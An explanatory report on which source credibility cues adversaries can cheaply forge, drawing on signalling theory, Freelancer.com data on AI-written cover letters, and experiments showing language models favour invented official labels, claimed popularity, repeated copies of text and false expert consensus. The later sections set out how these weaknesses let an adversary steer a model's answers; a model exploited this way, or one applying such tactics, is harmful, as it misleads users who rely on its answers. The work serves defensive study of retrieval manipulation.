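# Which source credibility cues are cheap or costly for adversaries to forge

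## What makes a credibility cue hard to forge

A credibility cue is an observable feature of a source, other than the truth of its claims, that leads a reader to infer the source is reliable. Examples include a newspaper's name, a government web address, a registration number and twenty years of back issues. Readers rely on these cues because checking a claim directly takes time and often expertise they lack. Researchers have studied this reliance since the 1950s, at first by asking people which of several conflicting print or broadcast reports they found most believable.

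Language models have to decide which sources to believe when they answer a question from web pages that disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies how they do this, using two terms from older research. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, such as that a government office knows its own statistics. Reputed credibility rests on what third parties report about the source. An adversary is anyone, from a lone spammer to a state, who wants a model to treat an unreliable source as reliable. Adversaries can try to fake presumed credibility by imitating a trusted kind of source, or reputed credibility by arranging favorable reports from third parties. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which tests how models weigh cues in fictional cases, warns that its findings could help someone steer models with misleading descriptions of sources.

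A credibility cue is hard to forge when its forging cost is high. This cost is the least that an unreliable source must spend, in money, time and expected penalty, to display the cue. Some cues take a few minutes of typing to forge and others take years. Signalling theory explains why that difference matters and when it does not.

### Assessment signals and conventional signals

Donath's *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* uses two terms from biology to classify cues on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. An assessment signal requires the sender to have the quality it advertises. For example, a stag has to be strong to carry massive horns. A conventional signal is linked to the quality only by custom. Anyone can wear a T-shirt that reads "Gold's Gym Powerlifter", and once enough weak people do, the shirt no longer indicates strength.

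Conventional signals still survive because they take little effort for honest senders to produce and for readers to assess. An employer can skim a CV much faster than she can interview the applicant. Punishment keeps some of these signals honest. Donath observes that a waitress who pads her CV risks little, while someone who inflates a medical qualification may be punished severely. But someone has to check the signals, which carries its own risks. A person who tests the powerlifter's shirt by starting a fight will lose if the wearer is honest.

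The web address was already an ambiguous credibility cue. A post about oceanography seemed more credible if it came from whoi.edu, the domain of the oceanographic institute at Woods Hole, much as a letter does on headed paper. But the institute also gave accounts to support staff, so the address didn't show whether the writer was a prominent oceanographer or a temporary receptionist.

Donath's later paper, *Signals in Social Supernets* (2007), argues that a signal is reliable only if producing it deceptively costs more than it brings in. A car siren is a conventional signal, since anyone can buy one, and the law keeps it mostly honest. Donath also concedes that people with enough motivation can fake almost anything. They bought spray-on tans once a tan meant luxury, and they invented friends on social networks once a long list of friends meant status. It is therefore safer to treat the two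 kinds of signal as the ends of a scale of forging costs. In *Synthesized Social Signals*, Im, Tandon and colleagues tried to move online profiles toward the costly end by computing signals from an account's history, so that faking them would take more than typing a new biography.

### Spence's inequality

Economics has an exact version of the condition. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagines an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be but can see the applicant's education. Education separates good workers from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less. Write *b* for what a sender gains when the receiver believes it to be good, *c*(good) for what the signal costs a good sender and *c*(bad) for what it costs a bad one. The signal separates them when

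*c*(good) < *b* < *c*(bad).

The good sender pays, because the gain exceeds the cost, and the bad sender does not.

In Spence's example, workers in Group I are worth 1 to the employer and workers in Group II are worth 2. A unit of education costs a Group I worker 1 and a Group II worker ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everybody else, so reaching the threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. Reaching it costs *y*\* in Group I and *y*\*/2 in Group II, so only Group II workers gain from studying when *y*\*/2 < 1 < *y*\*, or 1 < *y*\* < 2. At a threshold of 1.5, a Group II worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 they would get without studying, while a Group I worker would end up with only 0.5 and so doesn't study.

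In this example, education doesn't raise productivity, and it sorts workers only because it costs the less productive ones more. Any education threshold between 1 and 2 sorts them perfectly, so raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no further information, but it costs the more productive workers far more.

Suppose a new tool lowers Group I workers' cost to ½ per unit of education. At the threshold of 1.5 they would also end up with 1.25, so both groups enrol and the diploma no longer distinguishes them. Moving the threshold does not help, because education now costs both groups the same at every level. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models a subtler case, in which senders choose whether to use AI on a piece of work. Over part of the quality range, AI saves the weaker sender more than the stronger one, and the two can end up submitting work of the same quality. *Making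 Talk Cheap* (2025) applies the same reasoning to job proposals that cost nothing to tailor.

Spence uses "signals" for features that the sender can alter and "indices" for features that nobody can alter. A person's age is an index because nobody can choose to change it. Unlike a job applicant's age, a website's apparent age can be altered, because the owner of a new site can buy an old domain name.

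### From handicaps to trade-offs

Spence's result depends on a signal being harder for some senders to produce than for others, but many biologists came to believe something close to the rule that burdensome signals are honest. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden, and in his later statements a deliberately wasteful one. The idea won wide acceptance after Alan Grafen published mathematical models in 1990 that he took to confirm it. Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that display stays honest in these models because the same increase in display burdens a weak male more than a strong one, almost exactly as in Spence's job market, and that waste plays no part. They add that a signal can also stay honest when the burden is the same for all senders but good senders gain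 more from it.

Donath's early paper used Zahavi's principle to define assessment signals, but her distinction holds without it. A stag's horns are a reliable signal because a weak stag could not carry them, regardless of how much energy a strong stag uses to do so.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved this for a broad class of games. Take a chick begging its parent for food. Let *z* be the amount of food that the parent hands over, *z*₀ the amount that the parent does best to give a chick in that condition, and *B*(*z*) the chick's benefit. Left to itself, the chick wants more than *z*₀. Honest begging requires a further term *T*(*z*), for whatever the signal costs or brings in, such that the chick's total payoff *B* + *T* peaks exactly at *z*₀. Leaving out higher-order terms, which can take any value,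 every such function has the form

*T*(*z*) = *D* − *B*′(*z*₀)(*z* − *z*₀) − (½*B*″(*z*₀) + *ε*)(*z* − *z*₀)², with *ε* > 0.

The part with *B*′ makes the chick's payoff level at *z*₀, and the squared part makes it fall away on either side, so that asking for a little more than the honest amount hurts. *D* is what the honest chick pays or receives for the signal itself. It does not appear in either condition, so an honest signal can be costly, free or even profitable. (This is the case in which costs and benefits add. Where they multiply, the terms do not separate so neatly, but free honest signals exist there too.)

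Honest signals that take almost no effort or resources to produce are easy to find. Donath describes Sconex, a social network for high-school students, which asked newcomers questions such as what colour the third-floor lockers were. Students at the school already knew the answer, but outsiders had to find it out. *Honest signalling made simple* (Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues) cites a paper wasp whose facial markings advertise fighting ability. The markings probably take few resources to grow, but other wasps are more aggressive towards a weak wasp that has a strong wasp's markings.

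*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the two explanations against each other in a laboratory experiment. In the experiment, 196 students in Budapest played a game in which high- and low-quality senders chose between two signals. Receivers saw the signal but not the sender's quality, and decided whether to give the sender a prize. A sender who got the prize won 1,200 forints, and a receiver won by giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one. In some games, the two signals cost the same. In others, the stronger signal cost every sender 1,500 forints extra. In the rest, it cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints extra and high-quality senders 200 extra.

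Receivers decided correctly 48.2% of the time with no surcharge and 51.8% of the time with a uniform surcharge, and neither rate was distinguishable from guessing. With the unequal surcharge, they reached 58.1%, a modest gain. It made no significant difference whether a good sender paid 100 forints for the strong signal, paid nothing or received 100. The uniform surcharge was larger than the prize, so in theory nobody should have paid it, and a fee that everyone could afford would have been a useful further test. Still, the pattern fits the trade-off theory and goes against Zahavi's.

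Chisausky and colleagues agree that the handicap principle is false as a universal rule, but they keep the handicap as one mechanism among several. When the cost of a stronger signal rises gradually, they argue, honest senders do bear some cost. The dispute matters little for the study of forgery, since both sides hold that the cost of cheating is what deters cheats. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) restate the trade-off view. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*, Zachar turns it into a practical question: what would this particular sender have to give up to fake the signal?

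A fee that is the same for every applicant screens sources by budget, much as an expensive car, in Donath's example, guarantees only that its owner is wealthy. If a certificate costs $500, every source that expects to gain more than $500 from it will buy it. If honest and hostile sources gain equally from being believable, either both buy it or neither does. The fee can separate them only when the honest ones gain more. Nestlings meet this condition, because even if begging attracts predators to hungry and sated chicks alike, the extra food is worth the risk only to a hungry chick. On the web, hostile sources may gain more than honest ones. A state may value one week of credibility for a propaganda site more than a village newspaper values a year of it, and the fee would then keep out the newspaper. A fee does still stop spammers whose sites earn only a few dollars each.

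### When forging pays

An adversary forges a cue when

*b* > *c* + *pL*.

Forging a cue pays when *b* > *c* + *pL*, where *b* is the benefit of displaying the cue, *c* is the money and time spent forging it, *p* is the chance that someone detects the forgery, and *L* is what the adversary then loses. The right-hand side is the forging cost. Suppose the cue is worth $5,000 to the adversary, the outlay is $1,000, the chance of detection is 10%, and the loss if detected is $20,000. The forging cost is $3,000, so the adversary goes ahead. If better checking raises the chance of detection to 30%, the forging cost rises to $7,000 and the forgery no longer pays.

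The risk of detection deters forgery only when the adversary has something to lose. If the adversary's only stake is a throwaway website worth $500, certain detection raises the cost of forging to only $1,500, and the forgery is still profitable. Spence made a related point that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accuracy, so signalling costs have to take the place of reputation. An anonymous web publisher is in a similar or worse position because it can return next month under another name.

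An adversary can obtain a credibility cue it does not deserve in four ways. It can fabricate the cue, for instance by drawing up a seal for an institute that does not exist. It can buy the cue, whether or not the seller is entitled to sell it. It can steal the cue by taking over an account or site that already carries it. Or it can earn the cue honestly, by behaving well until people trust it, and then abuse that trust. The money and effort required can differ by orders of magnitude between these routes, and the easiest route determines how hard the cue is to forge. For example, a reputation that took ten years to build is easy to forge if its owner has a weak password or is willing to sell the account.

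A cue is also easier to justify forging when the adversary can spread its cost over many sites. If a single $1,000 expense puts a cue on a hundred sites, each site needs to bring in only a little over $10 to make it worthwhile, before any penalty. The adversary can't spread the cost this way if the cue requires new work for every site.

### What a cue is worth

A cue's information value is its likelihood ratio, the share of reliable sources that display it divided by the share of hostile sources that do. When the cue is present, the reader should multiply the odds that the source is reliable by this ratio. When it is missing, the reader should instead multiply those odds by the share of reliable sources that lack it divided by the share of hostile sources that lack it.

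Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of reliable sources show a cue but only 10% of hostile sources do, because it is hard to forge. If the cue then becomes easy to forge, the hostile share rises to 70%. The table shows how likely a source with the cue is to be reliable in each case, for a reader who starts at even odds.

| | Ratio if the cue is present | Chance that the source is reliable | Ratio if the cue is absent | Chance that the source is reliable |
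|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging is expensive (80% against 10%) | 8 | 89% | 0.22 | 18% |
| Forging is cheap (80% against 70%) | 1.14 | 53% | 0.67 | 40% |

When a cue is expensive to forge, both its presence and its absence inform the reader. Once forgery is cheap, seeing the cue raises the reader's confidence in the source from 50% to only 53%, while not seeing it lowers that confidence to 40%, so the cue's absence becomes more informative than its presence. A reader who still applies the old ratio of 8 will be 89% confident when 53% is right, and the adversary benefits from that overconfidence. If 90% of hostile sources forge the cue, the ratio drops to 0.89 and displaying the cue counts slightly against a source.

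Adversaries differ in how much a cue is worth to them, so when the cost of forging it falls, more of them meet the forging condition. The share of hostile sources that display the cue then rises, which increases the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

A rare cue can be strong evidence when present, but its absence means little. If 5% of reliable sources and 0.1% of hostile ones hold some demanding accreditation, reliable sources are 50 times as likely to have it, which makes it very strong evidence of reliability. The ratio for lacking it is 0.95, which is almost no evidence either way, so it is a mistake to mark down every small outlet without the accreditation.

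The starting odds also matter. In a data void, a question on which few reliable pages exist, perhaps one page in ten is reliable. A cue with a ratio of 8 raises the probability that such a page is reliable to only 47%, and a cue with a ratio of 1.14 raises it to only 11%. Readers can also go wrong by multiplying the ratios of several cues as if adversaries had to obtain each one separately. Someone who buys a resold domain, an old address that has changed hands, gets its age and its inbound links in one purchase. Similarly, a hundred sites that agree count as only one source if they are Sybil identities, many names controlled by one party.

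The Budapest experiment gives a real ratio to compare with these invented ones. By the last rounds of the games with unequal surcharges, about 65% of high-quality senders used the strong signal and fewer than 10% of low-quality senders did, a ratio of at least 6.5. Receivers trusted the strong signal when they saw it but gave too little weight to its absence. Over those games as a whole, they gave the prize to 36% of the senders who showed the weak signal.

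### The eight cues and who can see them

A language model can take in text from sources during training and during retrieval. In training, developers have the model predict text across a vast collection of documents, which adjusts its numerical weights. The model learns facts and associations between source names and kinds of claim, but it doesn't record where each fact came from. In retrieval, software searches an index while the model is answering and adds text from selected pages to the model's input, often with their addresses. An adversary's page can affect training only if it is in the collection when the developers gather it, and any effect then lasts as long as the model stays in use. The page can affect retrieval only if it ranks well when someone asks the question, and that effect ends once the index drops it.

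*ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle conflicting documents, notes that retrieved pages range from authoritative references to conspiracy websites. In a preliminary trial, a model rated the trustworthiness of the retrieved pages before it rewrote its answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the score of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, rose from 85.03 to 85.19. This result covers only one small model on one test, but it gives little reason to think that simply asking a model to judge sources will help much. A model can judge sources only by the cues it receives, and it usually doesn't receive several of the eight main ones.

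| Cue | What it consists of | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The number of pages that make the same claim | The training process and the search index; a model with a few retrieved pages sees a small sample |
| Web address | The domain name and its ending | A model that receives the address with the text |
| Official styling | Institutional names, seals, legal or academic wording | A model reading the text; seals and layout only if it takes in the page as an image |
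| Registration | An entry in a company register, a website certificate or a platform's badge | Someone who checks with the registry or the issuer |
| Domain age | The time since someone first registered the address | Someone who consults the domain registry; a search index may keep its own estimate |
| Inbound links | Links or citations from established outlets | The search index |
| Track record | Years of earlier work under the same name | An index or archive that holds the earlier work |
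| Third-party accreditation | An outside body's endorsement of the source | Someone who consults that body's own list |

Even a visible cue may not affect how credible a model finds an article. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports tests in which seven models read screenshots of news pages, with one feature changed at a time. The outlet's brand and domain name shifted the models' credibility judgments, but the byline, a sentence attributing the claim to an authority, and the page format mostly did not.

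A page can claim in one sentence that its publisher is a registered company, founded in 1998, with accreditation from an international body. The registry entries behind that claim may be expensive to obtain, but anyone can write the sentence, so for a model that reads only the page it is the weakest kind of conventional signal. An adversary has to obtain the entries themselves only when the model, or the software around it, looks them up.

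## Cover letters on Freelancer.com before and after an AI writing tool

On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs such as building a website, freelancers used to win work partly by writing a letter that fitted the job. In April 2023 the company gave many of them a tool that wrote such a letter in one click. Two teams of economists have studied the company's records from before and after the launch. Their results are direct evidence of how readers respond when AI makes it easy to produce a signal that used to take effort.

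### The market and the tool

An employer posts a job with a short description and a price range. Freelancers bid by submitting a price and a written proposal that serves as a cover letter. The platform ranks the bids mainly by a reputation score based on each freelancer's past work and reviews. The employer can open a private chat with some bidders, which the economists call a callback, and then hires one of them or nobody. After the job, the two sides rate each other.

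Employers have to choose quickly among strangers. In one sample of coding jobs from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the average job drew 29 applications, almost all from people who had never worked for that employer. The letters averaged 89 words, and freelancers took an average of about a minute and a half to read the job post and apply. This was very little time, but a freelancer who wanted to send a tailored letter had to spend it again on every job.

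Freelancer.com launched the AI Bid Writer on 19 April 2023 without announcing it beforehand. The tool wrote a cover letter from the job description and the freelancer's profile, and the freelancer could edit the letter or send it unchanged. Only subscribers to the $8.95-a-month Plus plan or a more expensive one could use it. Employers could not see which plan a freelancer had or whether the tool had written a letter. OpenAI's GPT-4, released five weeks earlier, could write letters of similar quality, but it cost $20 a month and freelancers had to paste in each job post.

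Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers with access to the AI writing tool tried it, and it produced 16.8% of all cover letters sent after its launch. Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of those letters within a minute of clicking on the tool.

### More tailoring, less weight

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) analysed 5.8 million bids on 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. Each cover letter was scored from 0 (no shared words) to 1 on how closely its vocabulary matched the job post, with more weight given to words that few other texts contained. Before the AI writing tool launched, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher had a 17% better chance of winning the job.

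To isolate the tool's effect, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design. They subtracted the change in tailoring among freelancers without access from the change over the same months among freelancers with access, which removes anything that affected both groups equally. GPT-4 may have affected the groups differently, so they had to assume that its effect had settled within a month. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, an average that includes many letters written without the tool by freelancers who had access to it. For letters that the tool wrote, the estimated rise was 1.31 standard deviations.

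The two groups differed considerably. Freelancers with access to the tool sent about 19 bids in each week they were active, compared with two for those without it. But both groups had tailored their letters to a similar degree before the launch, and the result holds even if their trends diverged somewhat more after the launch than they ever had before it.

Freelancers who had tailored their letters least gained the most, so the tool narrowed the difference between senders that a signal depends on in Spence's model. Whether the tool helped anyone get work is less clear. An earlier version of the paper, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), reported that access raised callback rates. The revision puts the rise at about 5% and calls it only suggestive, because the result does not hold under the same check for diverging trends.

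Before the AI writing tool launched, one standard deviation more tailoring went with a callback chance about 0.49 percentage points higher, where the average chance was around 6%. After the launch, that difference fell by 52%, to about 0.24 points. The fall began in the first month and lasted until the data end. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers who had recently hired on the platform cut the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, while other employers cut it by 29%.

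This part of the study compares the whole market before and after the launch, with no control group, so GPT-4 and the publicity around ChatGPT may have caused some of the fall in the reward for tailoring. A change in the spread of scores cannot explain the whole fall, because the reward shrank at every level of tailoring.

Tailoring lost 70% of its weight with employers in letters written with the tool and 36% in letters written without it, so employers seem to have recognised some of the AI letters. The 36% figure is an imperfect measure of what honest writers lost, because some freelancers who didn't use the platform's tool were probably using ChatGPT. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that recruiters who knew applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people. Honest writers may therefore lose less when readers can tell their letters from AI ones.

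As tailoring came to matter less, the link between a freelancer's reputation score and the chance of a callback grew 22% stronger, although the link with job offers did not change detectably. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shift to a signal that AI cannot easily inflate. Employers may also simply have given up on the letters and worked down the list of bids, which would favour high scores because the score helps set the order of the list.

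Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) found the same shift in experiments reported in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. When the writers could use ChatGPT, employers and investors judged their expertise 4–9% less accurately, and demand for costlier information, such as background checks, rose by 6–9%. But among candidates from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and judgments became more accurate.

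### Why employers had valued the letters

*Making Talk Cheap*, by the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, covers a longer period on the same platform, from January 2021 to July 2024. It uses 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. A language model scored the letters from 0 to 18, mostly on whether they engaged with the particular job. A letter got no credit for tailoring if it was nearly identical to another by the same freelancer.

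Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. In jobs posted after March 2024, that fell to $15, while the equivalent figure for reputation rose from $28 to $46. Cui and colleagues found the same pattern using a different measure of tailoring and an earlier period.

Before ChatGPT, employers mainly valued cover letters that addressed their particular job. A one-standard-deviation increase in job-specific content was worth $27 to them, while the same increase in general quality, such as clear English and a professional tone, was worth less than $7. Freelancers could write the general part once and paste it into every application, so it was weak evidence of how much effort they had put into any particular one.

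Freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters, and this was true even among letters by the same person. They were also more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. Each extra point on the 18-point tailoring scale went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of a five-star finish. After March 2024 this relationship disappeared, although time spent and reputation still predicted good work. These figures cover only the freelancers whom employers hired, but they suggest that employers were right to stop relying on the letters.

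Among letters written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower for tailoring. But Cui and colleagues found that a freelancer who spent about three minutes more than usual editing the tool's draft had a noticeably better chance of winning the job. Employers may still notice signs of care that neither tailoring score captures. Another possible explanation is that freelancers spend more time on the jobs that suit them best.

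### A simulated market without letters

Many things changed on the platform after 2022, so Galdin and Silbert built a model to estimate what the loss of the signal would do by itself. As in Spence's model, abler workers find it easier to put effort into a signal. Galdin and Silbert inferred each freelancer's ability and the lowest pay they would accept from the price they asked before ChatGPT and the time they spent applying. They then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information, so that employers had to judge by price and visible characteristics such as reputation and country.

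| Group of freelancers | Simulated change in how often employers hire them |
|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | −19% |
| Least able fifth | +14% |
| Ablest fifth, among those who need the highest pay | −24% |
| Least able fifth, among those who need the highest pay | +39% |
| Newcomers who have never won a job on the platform | −7% |
| Freelancers with a high reputation | +2% |

More able freelancers tend to need somewhat higher pay, and a good cover letter used to help them justify it. Without letters, employers choose more by price, and the lower bidders are less able on average. Winning bids fall by 5% and the number of hires by 1.5%. Employers are about as well off as before, because lower pay makes up for weaker hires, but freelancers are worse off.

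The simulation depends on the model's definition of ability, which is inferred from the time a freelancer spent applying. An excellent programmer who wrote quick, careless letters would therefore be classed as weak. The inferred ability does predict five-star work, which is some evidence for the definition.

Cui and colleagues, however, found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project in the five months after the launch. The two hiring results are easy to reconcile, because a fall of 1.5% would be hard to detect in five months of data. The total can also stay the same while the jobs go to different people, and Cui and colleagues did not measure the ability of the people hired. The simulation also removes the signal completely, whereas in 2023 tailoring still counted about half as much toward callbacks as it had before.

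Wages are harder to reconcile, since even half of a 5% fall might have been visible. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average winning bid dropped from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 afterwards, but many other things changed over the several years compared. The simulation is best taken as an estimate of how the market would change if letters became worthless, not as a measurement of what has already happened.

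Cui and colleagues suggest that reputation partly substitutes for the letters, which would explain why hiring held up. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. The letters had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, which corresponds to about 30% of the variation. If these estimates are right, employers lost an informative cue and relied instead on one that was harder to forge but only weakly related to ability.

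The 3% figure, however, covers only the kind of ability that freelancers could show through effort on a letter. Reputation may reflect other qualities that employers want, such as reliability, and it continued to predict five-star work after the letters had stopped doing so. Reputation is therefore still useful to employers, but it does not replace the information they lost from the letters. Even when a cue is hard to forge, the information it carries may not be what the reader needs.

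### From freelancers to web sources

A small specialist website could once stand out through detailed, well-organised writing. When any site can produce such writing in seconds, readers who cannot tell which pages took work have reason to discount all of them, so honest publishers can expect to lose this signal too.

Newcomers suffer most from the move to cues that are harder to forge. Before ChatGPT, 71% of the freelancers in Galdin and Silbert's sample had never won a job on the platform when they applied, and a good letter was one of the few ways they could show their ability. A new local newspaper is in a similar position if search engines and language models respond to easily generated text by relying more on domain age, inbound links and years of back issues. Cui and colleagues warn that the loss could be worse in markets with fewer alternative signals, such as the market for first-time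 job seekers. The closest parallel on the web is a data void, where there may be no established source to rely on.

In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers give applicants live tests, or hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. Similarly, readers can check a sample of a web source's claims directly, but this is slower than relying on cues.

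The comparison is weaker on motives. Most freelancers who used the tool presumably wanted to do the job and get paid for it, and one who did it badly risked a poor review. An adversary on the web benefits from the reader's mistake itself. It also has every reason to forge whatever cue readers turn to next, so switching cues may not work for long against a propaganda network, even though it worked against freelancers with a writing tool.

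Freelancer.com also protects the reputation scores that its employers fell back on. The company computes them from work done and reviewed on its own platform, and it handles the payments, so freelancers could not simply write their own scores. Nobody keeps such a record for the open web, where adversaries can build false track records.

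## An experiment on which sources language models believe

A forged cue is useful to an adversary only if it changes a model's answer. In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that disagreed on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and tested which features of the text changed a model's answer. They found that relevance to the question mattered a great deal, but scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to find convincing, made little difference.

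Those tests concerned a page's content and style, whereas *Whose Facts Win?*, by Jakob Schuster, Vagrant Gautam and Katja Markert, keeps the text almost identical and changes the named source. The models favoured facts attributed to a government agency or newspaper, even though these sources were all invented. This preference disappeared when the opposing text appeared twice.

### Invented facts from invented sources

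The experiment tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They have between 3 and 72 billion parameters and come from four families: Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Each model received two short tables about the same fictional person, building, event or other entity. The tables differed in only one detail. In one pair, both described a small business owner called Sarah Kim, but one gave her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model had to choose the correct date by answering A or B. The researchers built 7,440 such pairs from 373 entities.

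Sarah Kim doesn't exist, so the models could not use facts about her from training. Neither date was more plausible than the other. When the tables named no source, the models chose the altered values about half the time.

The sources were fictional too. Government agencies had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights". Newspaper names combined common American titles, such as "Herald", with invented places. Social media users had names like @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals had ordinary American names like Natalie Kennedy.

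Many models lean towards the first or the second option whatever it contains. The researchers therefore showed every pair in both orders and measured only the change that the source labels made:

preference = P(A with source labels) − P(A without source labels),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to version A, rescaled so that A and B add up to 100%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives version A a probability of 70% when A's table comes first and neither table has a source. Attributing A to a civil registry and B to a social media user raises this to 82%, a shift of 12 points. When B's table comes first, the same attributions raise A's probability from 30% to 44%, a shift of 14 points. The model's "preference" for the registry over the user on this pair means only the average of these two shifts, 13 points.

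### Credit for a typed label

All 13 models favoured a fact with any kind of named source over one marked "No source available". When the two tables named different kinds of source, the overall ranking put government first, newspapers second and individuals last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. The overall ranking held when the wording of the instructions and the answer symbols were changed. The advantage of having a named source shrank when only the labels in the prompt mentioned sources, so some of that advantage depends on the prompt drawing attention to sources.

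The researchers then added popularity figures, and all the models favoured newspapers with a larger stated circulation and social media accounts with more stated followers. When the same numbers appeared as article IDs, the preference disappeared, so the models were responding to claimed popularity and not just to larger numbers. A person's academic title, age and gender had only weak effects.

The experiment identified a source as a government agency or a newspaper with only a few words above a table, so the source needed no real institution or readership behind it. When such a label is part of a page's own text, anyone can write it, and a model that behaves this way can be exploited by anyone who makes a page look like an official body's.

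A model's judgment of which sources are credible is an imperfect guide to how it will use them. The researchers asked each model to choose the more credible of two sources, without showing it any conflicting facts, in 15 kinds of comparison. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model favoured the same kind of source as in the main experiment, and more strongly. In 38 cases, it significantly favoured the opposite kind. The models also agreed with each other more when asked directly, so a survey of their stated ratings would overstate how similar their answers are.

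A careful reader might decline to choose between two equally plausible dates with no way to check either. When the researchers offered the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, with or without source labels. Only two models gave it more than 50% in either condition. Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59% without labels and 46% with them, while Qwen2.5-14B rose from 46% to 56% when labels were added. Eleven models still produced the same ranking of sources with this option available.

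### Repeated text and independent agreement

In the next tests, a government agency supported one version of a fact and social media users supported the other. The researchers varied the number of users and the number of times the users' table appeared. They measured how far each arrangement moved the models' preference from the baseline of one agency against one user.

| Support for the social media version | Accounts named | Copies of the table | Average change in preference |
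|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two accounts, named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

All the models switched to the social media version whenever the table appeared twice, but they stayed with the government agency when two accounts shared one table.

The change followed the number of copies rather than the number of independent witnesses. With two copies, attributing the second to a different account added only about four points. If the number of witnesses had determined the change, the two arrangements with two accounts would have had similar effects, and showing one account's table twice would have had no effect, since it adds no witness.

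Agreement between independent sources should count for more than one source's claim because separate sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. If two sources each have a likelihood ratio of 3 and err independently, their agreement has a ratio of 9, while one source repeating itself still has a ratio of 3. A model that gives a claim more weight when it is repeated therefore treats an adversary's second copy as new evidence.

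Most models also preferred an unattributed table shown twice to a table with a named source shown once, reversing their earlier preference. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side named a source, so source labels weaken the effect somewhat. Schuster and colleagues compare the result to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people judge a statement more accurate if they have seen it before.

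An adversary can copy a page with almost no effort. Getting both copies into the model's input is harder, but mass publication makes it more likely.

### Warnings and retraining

The researchers added an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option, with the warning that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction moved answers back towards the original ranking, but in most cases not far enough. Only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, kept consistently to its original ranking.

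Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow set of examples, worked better. The researchers kept one copy of Gemma-3-4B fixed as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the same answers even when a table was repeated. Write *t*(single) for the teacher's answer probabilities when each table appears once, and *s*(single) and *s*(repeated) for the student's. Training minimised

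0.2 × *D*(*t*(single), *s*(single)) + 0.8 × *D*(*t*(single), *s*(repeated)),

where *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student for changing its answer because a table appeared twice.

The researchers trained the student only on newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. They also told it to consider source credibility. The table gives the results in points.

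| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The training took less than an hour on one graphics card, so developers could afford to try it on larger models. But it protects against only one forged cue. The student still gave unearned credit to an invented agency, and gave it more than before training when the opposing source was a social media user. The researchers also repeated tables word for word, so the experiment does not test whether the protection extends to reworded copies, which an adversary with a language model can produce by the hundreds at little cost.

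The setting was artificial in other ways. All the prompts were in English, and the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, had to answer without reasoning first. Because the facts were invented, the models could judge them only by the labels and the repetition. That resembles a data void more than an ordinary question, where a model's own knowledge can count against a false claim.

### False claims about experts

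A false claim about what experts think can override a model's own relevant knowledge. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, general reasoning and ethics. On the first two, the models got at least 88% right unaided. They then added a sentence saying that friends, experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. The researchers chose that answer at random, so it was right half the time whichever group the sentence named.

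When nine "experts" agreed on a wrong answer, the models followed them on 37% of the reading questions, 39% of the reasoning questions and 64% of the ethics questions. When the sentence named nine other language models instead, the figures were 16%, 16% and 39%. Friends had about the same influence as other language models.

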